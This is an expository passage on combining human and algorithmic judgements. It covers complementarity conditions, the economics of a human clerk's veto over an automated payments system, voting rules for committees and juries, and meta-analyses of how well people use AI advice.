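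Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, turned this into an exact condition. They divide cases into kinds, on each of which the algorithm has an average error a and the human an average error h. On each kind, the combined error lies between the two, at a point set by the weight w, from 0 to 1, that the human's view receives. The pair's average error is then the algorithm's average error minus the average of w(a − h). If the algorithm is the better judge overall, the pair beats both members whenever the average of w(a − h) is positive. In the notation of the paper, where H and A are the average errors of the human and the algorithm, the condition is

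(H − A) · E[w] < Cov(w, a − h).

The left side is the human's overall disadvantage times the average weight on the human's view. The covariance on the right is large if the human gets more weight on the kinds of cases where the algorithm does relatively badly.

In one example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 and is off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.50. Patient records are of two equally common kinds, and the doctor's grade gets a weight of 25% on the first kind and 75% on the second. In one version, the doctor's errors on the two kinds are 1.00 and 0.50, and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65. The covariance between the doctor's weight and the doctor's accuracy relative to the algorithm is 0.10, below the 0.125 needed to beat the algorithm, and the combined error is 0.53. In another version, the doctor's errors are 1.15 and 0.35, and the algorithm's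 are 0.20 and 0.80. The average errors and the weights are the same, but the covariance rises to 0.175 and the combined error falls to 0.45. There is more to gain from combining the two when their relative skill varies more between kinds of case, provided that the weights follow that variation.

The pair can never meet the condition, and so cannot beat both members, if one member is at least as good on every kind of case or if the human's view gets the same weight everywhere. Donahue and colleagues also prove that it is impossible if both judges have constant error rates. Their model assumes that the combined error on each kind of case is no lower than the better judge's, so this result does not contradict the 86.8% that two judges of constant skill reach by pooling their confidence.

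By the same reasoning, complementarity requires the pair to make worse decisions than the unaided human on some kinds of case. If the pair beat the human on every kind, the algorithm would have to be better than the human on every kind, and then the pair could not beat the algorithm. In the second version of the example, the error on the second kind of record rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the kinds correspond to groups of patients, one group gets worse decisions than it would have from the human alone.

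### What the company has to know

Donahue and colleagues' condition shows when a given set of weights succeeds, but a company still has to find weights that meet it. Peng and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem rules out the shortcut of combining well-calibrated judges' probabilities by a fixed formula. A small example in the style of their proof shows what goes wrong.

Suppose a company has 32 payments to review, of which 29 are good and 3 are bad. The first judge is certain that 2 of the good ones are good and gives each of the other 30 a 90% chance of being good. The second judge is certain about the remaining 27 good ones and gives the other 5 payments a 40% chance. Both judges are perfectly calibrated, since 27 of the 30 are good and so are 2 of the 5. Averaging their probabilities gives each bad payment a 65% chance of being good, so the company releases all 3. The first judge alone also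 makes 3 errors, but the second makes only 2, because it blocks all 5 doubtful payments, including 2 good ones. If the judges swap roles on another 32 payments like these, averaging makes 6 errors in 64 payments, while each judge alone makes 5. Following whichever judge is more confident also makes 6 errors.

Yet the two reports together are enough to judge all 64 payments correctly. Whenever one judge gives 90% and the other 40%, the payment is bad. A company with records of both judges' reports and the true outcomes would soon notice this, but it can't be deduced from each judge being well calibrated. A judge's 90% is correct on average but badly wrong when the other judge gives 40%.

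Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the theorem. One is independence between the judges, which nobody can guarantee when a person and a machine look at the same case. The other is to learn from data how the two judges behave together. There is also an exception that requires neither. A calibrated judge who gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100% is never wrong, so can always safely overrule the other. Peng and colleagues suggest having one party make the decisions and the other correct only obvious mistakes. The theorem concerns the number of wrong yes-or-no decisions. If the aim is instead to minimise the squared error of a probability forecast, the average of the reports is guaranteed to do at least as well as the less accurate judge.

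Campagner and colleagues look at outcomes rather than the formula. By their condition, a human and a machine together improve on the more accurate of the two only if the less accurate one is right in most of the disagreements that go its way. They checked this against seven clinical datasets. The pair beat both members in three, and in those the doctors alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four the AI was more accurate, and the doctors were right in only 39% to 49% of the disagreements in which they kept their own answer. Seven datasets, several with simulated AI systems, can't show that a stronger AI causes this, but in none of them did a weaker human improve on a stronger machine.

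### Forecasts by people and language models

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines when a person who doesn't know how good an AI is has some way of using its forecast that is guaranteed to beat their own best forecast. This is a lower bar than beating both the person and the AI. If the person knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth, any new information in them would be enough. Without that knowledge, it is enough that the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum positive covariance with the truth and that the AI's errors are not positively correlated with the person's. Some positive correlation is tolerable, but only if the person's own forecasts are noisy enough. In the paper's model, the covariance of the errors must be smaller than the minimum covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, multiplied by the share of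 the variance in the person's forecasts that is noise.

They then compared the errors of GPT-5 and a smaller version of it with those of people. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the errors had a correlation of 0.96. This may overstate how similarly people and the model reason, because two forecasters who both stay close to 50% on yes-or-no questions will miss by similar amounts in the same direction. Still, the model's forecasts added almost nothing to the people's. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.154 after being rescaled to fit the outcomes as well as possible, and adding the model's forecasts left it at 0.154.

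The second dataset covered 43 social science experiments, for which people and the model had predicted the size of the effects. The model was much the weaker judge, with an error of 0.0285 against 0.0052 for the rescaled human predictions. The correlation between their errors was only 0.22, and adding the model's predictions reduced the human error by about 3%. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts intended to make the model's errors differ from people's. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation. It used the social science experiments and a prompt that asked the model to argue against the obvious view. The model's own error rose to 0.0351, but adding its predictions now reduced the human error by more than 6%. An improvement that small on 43 experiments could be chance, and newer models may make different mistakes. Still, the theory predicts that a model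 can become less accurate and yet improve the combined prediction more, as happened here.

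## When does a weak veto pay for the good actions it blocks?

An ordinary clerk's flag is less reliable than the system's approval, so unless most payments are bad, the clerk's veto lowers accuracy. A company may want the veto anyway, because a fraud can cost far more than a wrongly stopped payment. To decide, it has to compare the losses the veto prevents with the clerk's wages plus the value of the good actions the veto blocks.

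### The break-even condition

A veto changes the outcome only when the system approves an action and the clerk objects. Sometimes the action is bad and the company avoids a loss, and sometimes it is good and the company loses its value. The veto pays when

b · m · c · L > (1 − b) · s · f · V + R.

On the left, b is the share of proposed actions that are bad, m is the share of those the system misses, c is the share of those misses the clerk catches, and L is the loss the company avoids with each catch. On the right, 1 − b is the share of proposed actions that are good, s is the share of those the system approves, f is the share of those approved actions the clerk blocks, and V is what a blocked good action would have been worth. R is the average cost of reviewing per proposed action.

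In the payments example, m is 0.05, c is 0.80, s is 0.95 and f is 0.20. If reviewing is free, the condition becomes 0.04 · b · L > 0.19 · (1 − b) · V. The veto is then worthwhile only if a fraud costs more than 4.75 · (1 − b)/b times as much as blocking a good payment.

| Share of payments that are bad | Bad payments the veto stops, per 10,000 | Good payments the veto blocks, per 10,000 | Break-even ratio of L to V |
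|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 950 | 4.75 |
| 10% | 40 | 1,710 | 43 |
| 1% | 4 | 1,881 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 1,898 | 4,745 |

The clerk blocks nearly the same number of good payments in each of the last three rows, but has far fewer frauds to catch. The investigator whose rare flags are usually right would break even at a ratio of about 31 if 1% of payments were bad.

The figure 4.75 is the system's odds of being right divided by the clerk's, so a better system makes the veto harder to justify. If the company buys a system that is right 99% of the time, the break-even ratio at a 1% base rate rises from 470 to 2,450, although the clerk is as good as before. The veto is also harder to justify if the system and the clerk tend to make the same mistakes. If good forgeries fool both, so that the clerk catches only two of every five frauds the system misses instead of four, every ratio in the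 table doubles.

Reviewing usually costs money, and it costs most when bad actions are rare, because the clerk has to look at almost everything. Suppose 1% of payments are bad, a fraud costs $5,000, a wrongly blocked payment costs $10 in phone calls and delay, and a review costs $2. The ratio of L to V is 500, so the veto would pay if reviews cost nothing. But in 10,000 payments the clerk reviews the 9,410 that the system approves, which costs $18,820, and blocks 1,881 good ones, which costs $18,810. The clerk stops four frauds, which saves only $20,000. The veto would break even if a fraud cost about $9,400. If payments of all sizes are equally likely to be fraudulent, the company could have the clerk review only those above that amount.

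V depends heavily on what happens after a block. If the clerk can call the customer and release the payment an hour later, V is small. If the payment was a deposit on a house and the sale falls through, V may be larger than the loss from a typical fraud.

People are not good at making this comparison by feel. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) gave 207 people $25 each and told them the chance that a random draw would produce a black ball and cost them $20. Participants could buy protection for $5, and the researchers asked how much they would pay for a warning with known error rates. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, a warning is worth the losses it prevents minus the money spent on unneeded protection, which has the same form as the break-even condition. At a 10% chance of a black ball, ten extra percentage points of false alarms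 lower the warning's value by 45 cents, while ten extra points of misses lower it by 15 cents.

The participants paid too much for poor warnings and too little for good ones. When the black ball was unlikely, their offers did not fall enough as false alarms became more costly, and when it was likely, their offers did not fall enough as misses became more costly. Ugarov and colleagues think that people fail to distinguish the two kinds of error. The game involved small sums, but managers who think the same way would overvalue a veto on rare bad actions, since nearly all of the loss from its errors comes from false alarms.

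### Costs and base rates as a fixed bias

The weighted vote can account for how much each kind of error matters in the same way as it accounts for the base rate. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, keep the log-odds weights and add two constants to the total for going ahead. The first is the base-rate term, the log-odds that the action is good. The second is the logarithm of V/L, where V is the benefit of deciding correctly when the action is good and L is the benefit of deciding correctly when it is bad. The action goes ahead if the total is above zero. They doubt that the second constant is zero in a criminal trial, for instance, where people may consider a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal.

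When 1% of payments are bad and a fraud costs 470 times as much as a blocked payment, the constants are 4.60 and −6.15. Their sum, −1.56, cancels the difference between the system's weight of 2.94 and the clerk's 1.39. If a fraud costs more than 470 times as much, the clerk's flag outweighs the system's approval.

The stakes ratio, bL divided by (1 − b)V, is the loss from all the bad payments in a batch if the company released everything, divided by the value of all the good ones. The two constants always add up to minus the logarithm of this ratio. Without review costs, the veto is worthwhile when the stakes ratio exceeds 4.75. For a given system and clerk, the stakes ratio determines the best rule.

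| Best rule | Stakes ratio | L/V if half of payments are bad | L/V if 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | below 0.013 | below 0.013 | below 1.3 |
| Release if either approves | 0.013 to 0.21 | 0.013 to 0.21 | 1.3 to 21 |
| Follow the system | 0.21 to 4.75 | 0.21 to 4.75 | 21 to 470 |
| Veto (both must approve) | 4.75 to 76 | 4.75 to 76 | 470 to 7,524 |
| Block everything | above 76 | above 76 | above 7,524 |

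If 1% of payments are bad and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the company should release even the payments that both judges flag, because 57% of those are good. If a fraud is expensive enough, the company should block a payment even when both judges approve it. Nitzan and Paroush state more generally that the decision maker should not consult the judges at all if the constants together outweigh all the judges' weights. A veto is therefore the right rule only within a band between these extremes. A company that wants a veto because a mistake would be catastrophic should check that the mistake is not so expensive that it should block every payment.

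A low base rate and a high cost can also offset each other. If 1% of payments are bad and allowing a fraud costs 99 times as much as blocking a good payment, the constants sum to zero and the company should follow the system, as it would with equal base rates and equal costs.

### Making the system stricter instead

The table assumes that the system only approves or flags. If it also computes a score and flags everything above a cut-off, a company that fears fraud can lower the cut-off and leave the clerk out. Under the bell-curve model from the previous section, this works better than the veto.

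The system's d′, the distance between the average scores of bad and good payments, is 3.29 standard deviations. The veto lets through 1% of bad payments, and a stricter system that does the same would block this share of good ones:

1. The lowest 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average, so the cut-off has to be 2.33 below the average score of bad payments.
2. That point is 3.29 − 2.33 = 0.96 standard deviations above the average score of good payments.
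3. About 17% of a bell curve lies more than 0.96 standard deviations above its average, so the system blocks 17% of good payments.

The veto blocks 24% of good payments and lets through 1% of bad ones. The strong system alone, with a cut-off strict enough to block the same 24%, would let through only 0.5% of bad payments. This stricter system is better than the veto whatever a fraud costs, and it doesn't need a clerk. The break-even ratio of 4.75 therefore makes the veto look better than it is, because it compares the veto with a system whose cut-off suits a stakes ratio of one.

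The veto does worse because it applies regardless of the system's score. The clerk blocks a fifth of good payments, whether the system passes them easily or barely. The company could instead use the clerk's verdict to move the system's cut-off. The verdict shifts the log-odds by 1.39, which corresponds to 1.39/3.29 = 0.42 standard deviations on the system's scale. The cut-off should be 0.42 standard deviations above its middle position when the clerk approves and 0.42 below it when the clerk objects.

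| Arrangement | Bad payments let through | Good payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| System alone, usual cut-off | 5% | 5% |
| Clerk's veto | 1% | 24% |
| Stricter system, no clerk | 1% | 17% |
| Cut-off that depends on the clerk's opinion | 1% | 11% |

These results depend on the shape of the curves. In the model, most of the frauds that the system misses score just below the cut-off, so a small change catches many of them. But a real system can score a fraud far below the cut-off. For example, a thief who has taken over a customer's account may make a payment in a familiar supplier's name that looks normal. If the missed frauds had the same spread of scores as the good payments the system approves, moving the cut-off to catch four out of five of them would block 81% of good payments. A clerk who knows the supplier's real bank details could catch as many while blocking the usual 24%.

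A few such cases are enough to change the result. Suppose one bad payment in 100 looks exactly like a good one to the system, the rest follow the bell curve, and the clerk catches 80% of both kinds of bad payment. If the stricter system and the veto each block 24% of good payments, the stricter system lets through 1.24% of bad ones and the veto 1.18%. The comparison depends on the frauds with the least suspicious scores, where the bell curve is least reliable. Testing that part of the curve takes many known frauds, because only about five in 500 would score below the stricter cut-off.

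A clerk who sees the same information as the system and finds the same payments convincing gives the company little more than it could get by adjusting the system's approval threshold.

### Organisations that need every approval, or only one

A company with several reviewers can require any number of approvals, so it has more choices than a veto or no veto. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, work out the best number for a committee whose members are all equally good at recognising good projects and equally good at recognising bad ones. They summarise the projects by a single figure, which equals the stakes ratio. A ratio of one means that a randomly chosen project would break even on average.

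If the members make both kinds of mistake equally often and the stakes ratio is 1, a simple majority is best. If the ratio is above 1 and the members are at least as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, the committee should require more than half of the votes. Unanimity is best only when the ratio is so high that a single objection outweighs everyone else's approval. If each member is right 80% of the time, that means a ratio above 1 for a committee of two, 4 for three and 64 for five.

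Sah and Stiglitz also prove that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number should grow more slowly than the committee. When both kinds of mistake are equally common, each new member raises the required number by about half a vote, because each objection cancels one approval and only the margin matters. At a stakes ratio of 10, approvals from 80% accurate clerks must outnumber objections by at least two. Three clerks must therefore all approve, but six out of nine are enough, as are 52 out of 101. If a company instead gives every new reviewer a veto, the required number grows as fast as the committee. Five 80% accurate clerks, each with a veto, would block 67% of good payments.

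The order of review affects how many evaluations are needed. In a committee, every member evaluates every project. In a hierarchy, each level evaluates only the projects that the level below has approved. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so review of a project stops once someone approves it. A hierarchy accepts the same projects as a committee that requires unanimous approval, but it can need far fewer evaluations.

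If the system reviews first and 1% of payments are bad, a clerk with a veto has to check 9,410 of every 10,000 payments, while a clerk who can only release payments the system has flagged checks 590. The second clerk would release 396 good payments and 19 bad ones, which is worthwhile if a fraud costs less than 21 times as much as a blocked good payment. So when bad payments are this rare, using a clerk to add protection takes about 16 times as much of the clerk's time as using one to undo unnecessary blocks.

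The analysis so far treats each reviewer's error rates as fixed. But Sah and Stiglitz argued in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) that an organisation's structure also influences the kinds of errors individuals make within it. A reviewer whose objection is final may apply a different standard from one who is easily outvoted.

### When voters anticipate each other

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who vote strategically. In the model, requiring a unanimous verdict can make convicting an innocent defendant more likely, although people usually defend the requirement as a protection for the innocent. The probability of convicting an innocent defendant may even rise with the size of the jury.

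The argument also applies to three clerks, each right 80% of the time, who must all approve a payment before the company releases it. Suppose the stakes ratio is one and the clerks vote at the same time without talking. If each votes according to their own judgment, they let through only 0.8% of bad payments but block 49% of good ones.

A clerk who finds a payment suspicious can reason that objecting changes the outcome only if the other two clerks approve, because a single objection blocks the payment. But if both approve, their approvals are 16 to 1 evidence that the payment is good, which outweighs the clerk's own 4 to 1 evidence that it is bad. So an objection that changes the outcome is probably a mistake, and the clerk should approve.

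This advice fails if every clerk always follows it, because their approvals would then carry no information and a suspicious clerk would do better to object. The model therefore uses a Nash equilibrium, in which no clerk gains by changing strategy alone. Here each clerk approves 29% of the payments they find suspicious. At that rate, the others' approvals are just weak enough as evidence that a suspicious clerk does equally well by approving or objecting.

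In this equilibrium, 7.9% of bad payments get through, ten times as many as with honest votes, and the clerks still block 37% of good ones. With twelve clerks, each approves 81% of suspicious payments, and 13.9% of bad payments get through. A majority vote of the same twelve, with a coin toss on ties, would let through 1.2% of bad payments.

Anticipation can make a group more accurate. The three clerks are right 77.6% of the time in equilibrium and 75.2% of the time if they vote honestly, because unanimity is too strict a rule at these stakes and their strategic approvals partly correct it. But those approvals also weaken the protection against bad payments, which is the usual reason for requiring unanimity.

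The main reply, Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), argued that the model leaves out two features of real trials, mistrials and communication among jurors. When a jury can't agree, a single holdout does not acquit the defendant, and the case may go to another jury. A vote can then also matter when everyone else wants to acquit, which gives jurors a reason to take signs of innocence more seriously. If jurors can take a straw poll first, they learn what the others think and no longer have to guess it from the fact that their vote matters. Coughlan found general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium with either feature, and proved that unanimity then makes fewer errors than any other voting rule.

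Feddersen later studied whether voting rules give people reasons to talk. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes him saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought."

Experiments support part of the theory. *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (Anderson, Holt and colleagues, 2022) reviews several in which participants receive a private clue about a defendant's guilt and then vote. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that under unanimity, people with an "innocent" clue voted to convict 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six, so strategic voting occurs. But the groups of three wrongly convicted 19% of the time and the groups of six only 3%, whereas the theory predicts an increase. In an earlier experiment by Anderson and others with juries of twelve, people with an "innocent" clue voted to convict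 19% of the time under unanimity, while the model predicted 72%. Those juries convicted only twice in 120 rounds, and all their mistakes were acquittals. Straw polls worked much as Coughlan expected, since about 90% of people revealed their clue honestly.

### A proposer that expects a veto

The same reasoning applies to a system that proposes payments that a clerk may veto. The system's approval takes effect only if the clerk approves too, and the clerk's approval is itself evidence that the payment is good. If the system treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, it would on its own approve any payment that is more likely good than bad. With the clerk's check, it should approve payments that are up to four times as likely to be bad as good, because the clerk's approval would raise the odds that they are good to at least even.

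In the bell-curve model, loosening the system's cut-off raises the share of bad payments it approves from 5% to 11.1%. After the clerk's veto, 2.2% of bad payments get through, compared with 1% under the old cut-off. The share of good payments blocked falls only from 24% to 22%. The veto still provides some protection, but less than its designers would calculate from the system's old error rate.

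If the system's cut-off is set for a more accurate clerk than the real one, the veto provides almost no protection. Suppose the designers believe that the clerk is right 95% of the time and set the cut-off accordingly. The system then approves 22.7% of bad payments, and the real clerk misses a fifth of those, so 4.5% of all bad payments go through. That is almost as many as the 5% that would go through with no veto, and the company still blocks 20% of good payments. Engineers will arrive at the same lax cut-off without any strategic reasoning if they tune it for the best final results after the clerk's decision, using past decisions by a better clerk.

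Unless the stakes ratio is above 4.75, the system's approval outweighs the clerk's suspicion, so a clerk who shares the company's aims should never use the veto. Here anticipation helps, since it restores the system's 95% accuracy. The threshold also means that a clerk who approves everything may be behaving sensibly, and that a company that wants vetoes because frauds are expensive has to tell the clerk how expensive they are.

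Voting one after another does not by itself solve the problem. Dekel and Piccione proved in 2000 that any equilibrium of the simultaneous vote in which all voters use the same strategy is also an equilibrium of the sequential vote. A strategic voter already votes as if the others' votes have left the decision to them, so seeing those votes gives them no reason to vote differently.

People seem to find it much easier to learn from votes they can see than from votes they have to imagine. In Anderson and colleagues' own experiments, participants used what they could infer from earlier votes, but did not reliably draw the same inference when everyone voted at the same time. Juries that voted in sequence reached correct verdicts more often, mainly because they acquitted fewer guilty defendants. The only wrongful convictions also came from sequential voting, but they were extremely rare. These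 results suggest that a human clerk will take a system's visible approval into account without being told to.

The worst outcome occurs when each judge is wrong about the other. If the system has become laxer on the assumption that the clerk will catch its errors, while the clerk approves everything because the system used to be right 95% of the time, 11.1% of bad payments get through. That is more than twice as many as the system would have let through alone. To detect this, the company can measure the system's approvals before the clerk acts on them and tell the clerk the system's current miss rate.

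## How well do people combine a better machine's judgement with their own?

Unlike an ideal clerk, a real one has to guess how much weight the system's answer deserves. Researchers have tested how well people do this in hundreds of experiments. On average, people do better with a machine's help than without it. But when the machine is the better judge, they would usually do better still by copying its answer.

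### Pairs against their better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments came from 74 papers, out of 5,126 that their search found. Each experiment had to measure the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, so there were 370 results in all.

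The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. For example, if participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that the pairs scored 2.3 points lower than the baseline.

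| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against its better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choices between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

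How well people do with a machine's help depends heavily on whether they or the machine are better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and others, who gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time on several tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. On photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

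Part of the difference may simply be that people tend to keep their own answers, which does less harm when they are the better judge. If a clerk who is right 80% of the time gave way to a 95% accurate system at the rates found in the datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, the pair would score about 9 points below the system alone. If their accuracies were swapped, the pair would score only 2.4 points below the clerk alone at the same rates. That still wouldn't explain why pairs with a stronger human did better than the human alone. For that, people must have given way mainly when they were unsure or when they knew that the AI was good at that kind of case.

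On the hotel reviews, too, people could add little to the machine's judgement and had many chances to make it worse. If the judges' errors are independent, then under the bell-curve model used earlier for judges' confidence, the best possible combination of a 55% accurate person and a 73% accurate machine is 73.4% accurate.

The meta-analysis has several limits. The experiments were not randomly assigned to have a stronger human or a stronger AI, so the tasks may differ in other ways that matter. The meta-analysis compares the combination with whichever member did better alone, which a company may not know in advance. When the two are close, picking the higher of two noisy averages makes that baseline slightly too high. A single accuracy score also can't show whether people prevented a few very serious errors, which is often the reason for involving them.

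The results also vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular arrangement. By the usual measure, 97.7% of the variation comes from differences between the experiments rather than sampling error.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The losses are therefore evidence against letting people override the AI freely, but not against every rule that uses the human's answer.

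### How far people fall short of ideal use

To find out how much people lose, researchers need to know what the best use of the machine would achieve. Sorkin and Dai supplied a standard for this in 1994, which is the pooled discrimination of two independent judges, √(d′₁² + d′₂²).

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people with this ideal and six simpler strategies. Participants judged whether blue or orange was more common in images of random dots. The task was hard because the split was only 52 to 48. An automated aid was right 93% of the time. In one experiment it showed only its answer, and in the other two it also showed how strong the evidence was.

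The strategies give the following results for a person who is right 80% of the time without help (a d′ of 1.68) and an aid with a d′ of 2.95.

| How the person combines the two judgements | d′ of the pair |
|---|---|
| Weights both impressions by their reliability (the ideal) | 3.40 |
| Gives both impressions equal weight | 3.28 |
| Hears the aid's verdict, then shifts their own cut-off by the right amount | 3.09 |
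| Follows the better judge | 2.95 |
| Reports a signal if either judge does | 2.85 |
| Follows the aid in a random 93% of cases | 2.82 |
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | 2.21 |

The ideal accuracy is 95.5%, while following the aid gives 93% and tossing a coin gives 86.5%. Following the aid in 93% of cases is called probability matching. People often do this when betting on random events. If one outcome occurs 70% of the time, they bet on it about 70% of the time, although betting on it every time would win more often.

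Participants' aided performance came closest to the two least efficient strategies, which in this example are probability matching and the coin toss. This does not prove that people decide at random, since different habits can produce the same d′. Earlier researchers, who favored the strategy in the third row, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985, found that people shifted their cut-off in the right direction after hearing the aid's verdict, but not far enough. Bartlett and McCarley reply that anyone who sometimes defers to the aid will appear to have shifted their cut-off, whether or not they have.

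The payments example shows how unnatural the ideal is. If the system flags a payment, the clerk should release it only if the clerk's own impression, by itself, makes it more than 95% likely to be good. In the bell-curve model, a clerk who is right 80% of the time initially disagrees with the system on 23 of every 100 payments, but has a strong enough impression to overrule it on only 1.4. The clerk should therefore give way in about 16 of every 17 disagreements. At the rates from *Beyond AI advice*, the clerk would keep their own answer in 16 of the 23. People might defer more readily to a system this good, but they would have to defer far more often to come close to the ideal.

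Showing people how confident the machine is does not seem to solve the problem. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did about as well with plain verdicts as with graded ones. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, they then changed how the aid displayed its judgement, again without effect. Other researchers have found that graded warnings help, so the question remains open. Still, when an ideal rule combined the system's confidence with the clerk's vote, most of the gain came from the confidence. A company that has confidence scores should probably have software combine them with the clerk's vote instead of showing them to the clerk.

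People also use a good machine less efficiently than a poor one. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), people made nearly ideal use of an aid whose accuracy was close to chance, and very inefficient use of a reliable one. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis that tested aids of 60%, 85% and 96% reliability, explains why. Ignoring a very poor aid is close to the best way to use it, so people who ignore it look efficient. A person who is right 80% of the time could reach only 81% with a 60% accurate aid, so ignoring it loses one percentage point. With a 96% accurate aid the person could reach 97.4%, so ignoring it loses about 17. The reliable aids still helped people more in absolute terms.

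*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the pattern found with colored dots. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), people judged faces with an automated aid, and their results again fell closest to the least efficient strategies.

### Two mistakes that radiologists make

The dot experiments measure the loss but do not explain it well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes by giving radiologists an AI's predictions, which did not improve their average performance. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), the experiment found that this was because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its information as independent of their own.

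Economists call the second mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on the same X-ray and always flag the same people, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who doesn't realize this could count the same evidence twice and start a dangerous treatment.

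Amin and colleagues built a model to work out when this mistake makes an AI's help harmful. A person estimates a number, such as the severity of a disease. The person and the AI each have some of the many small, independent clues to it. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person has an amount of evidence h and the AI has an amount a, both measured as multiples of the evidence everyone has beforehand. The person knows h and a but assumes that λ is zero.

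The error follows in three steps:

1. The person gives each source a weight in proportion to its evidence, so the weights are 1/T for prior knowledge, h/T for the person's own clues and a/T for the AI's, where T = 1 + h + a.
2. If the sources were independent, the average squared error would be 1/T.
3. The shared clues push the person's and the AI's errors in the same direction, which adds 2λa/T². The person's average squared error is therefore 1/T + 2λa/T².

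The table shows the results for h = 1, where the person alone has an error of 0.500.

| AI's evidence (a) | Overlap (λ) | AI alone | Person with AI, neglecting the overlap | Person with AI, ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.667 | 0.432 | 0.430 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.667 | 0.544 | 0.498 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.500 | 0.378 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.198 |

In the second row, the AI makes the person worse. It knows little that the person doesn't, so its agreement mostly makes the person overconfident. Amin and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, the AI's help is harmful if a is less than (1 + h)(2λ − 1), so a weak AI can do harm where a stronger one might not.

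In the last row, the AI helps the person, but the AI alone would do better than the two together. With an overlap of 20%, this happens once the AI has more than about 3.1 times as much evidence as the person. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, relying on the AI alone eventually becomes the best option. If people used the AI ideally, adding their judgement would never make the result worse.

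The model assumes that people know how good the AI is, so it leaves out the radiologists' other mistake, which is giving the AI too little weight. Adding that mistake can lower or raise the error. If the person in the second row gives the AI half the weight it seems to deserve, the error falls from 0.544 to 0.509, because underweighting the AI partly makes up for counting the same clues twice. If the person in the last row gives a much better AI no more weight than their own judgement, the error rises from 0.211 to 0.294. With a strong AI, underweighting raises the error far more than counting the same clues twice does.

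### Do the results hold for current AI?

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were simple classifiers, so its results might not carry over to language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for AI that generates text or images. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

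AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain mistakes. The analysis also lags behind the newest models because it excludes papers that have not passed peer review. But its main result agrees with that of the earlier analysis, which covered different experiments and a different kind of AI.

Margondai and colleagues describe a clinical trial of GPT-4 that shows the same pattern. Doctors who could use the model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. A better machine can also make people less careful. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a high-quality AI put less effort into reviewing résumés and chose worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

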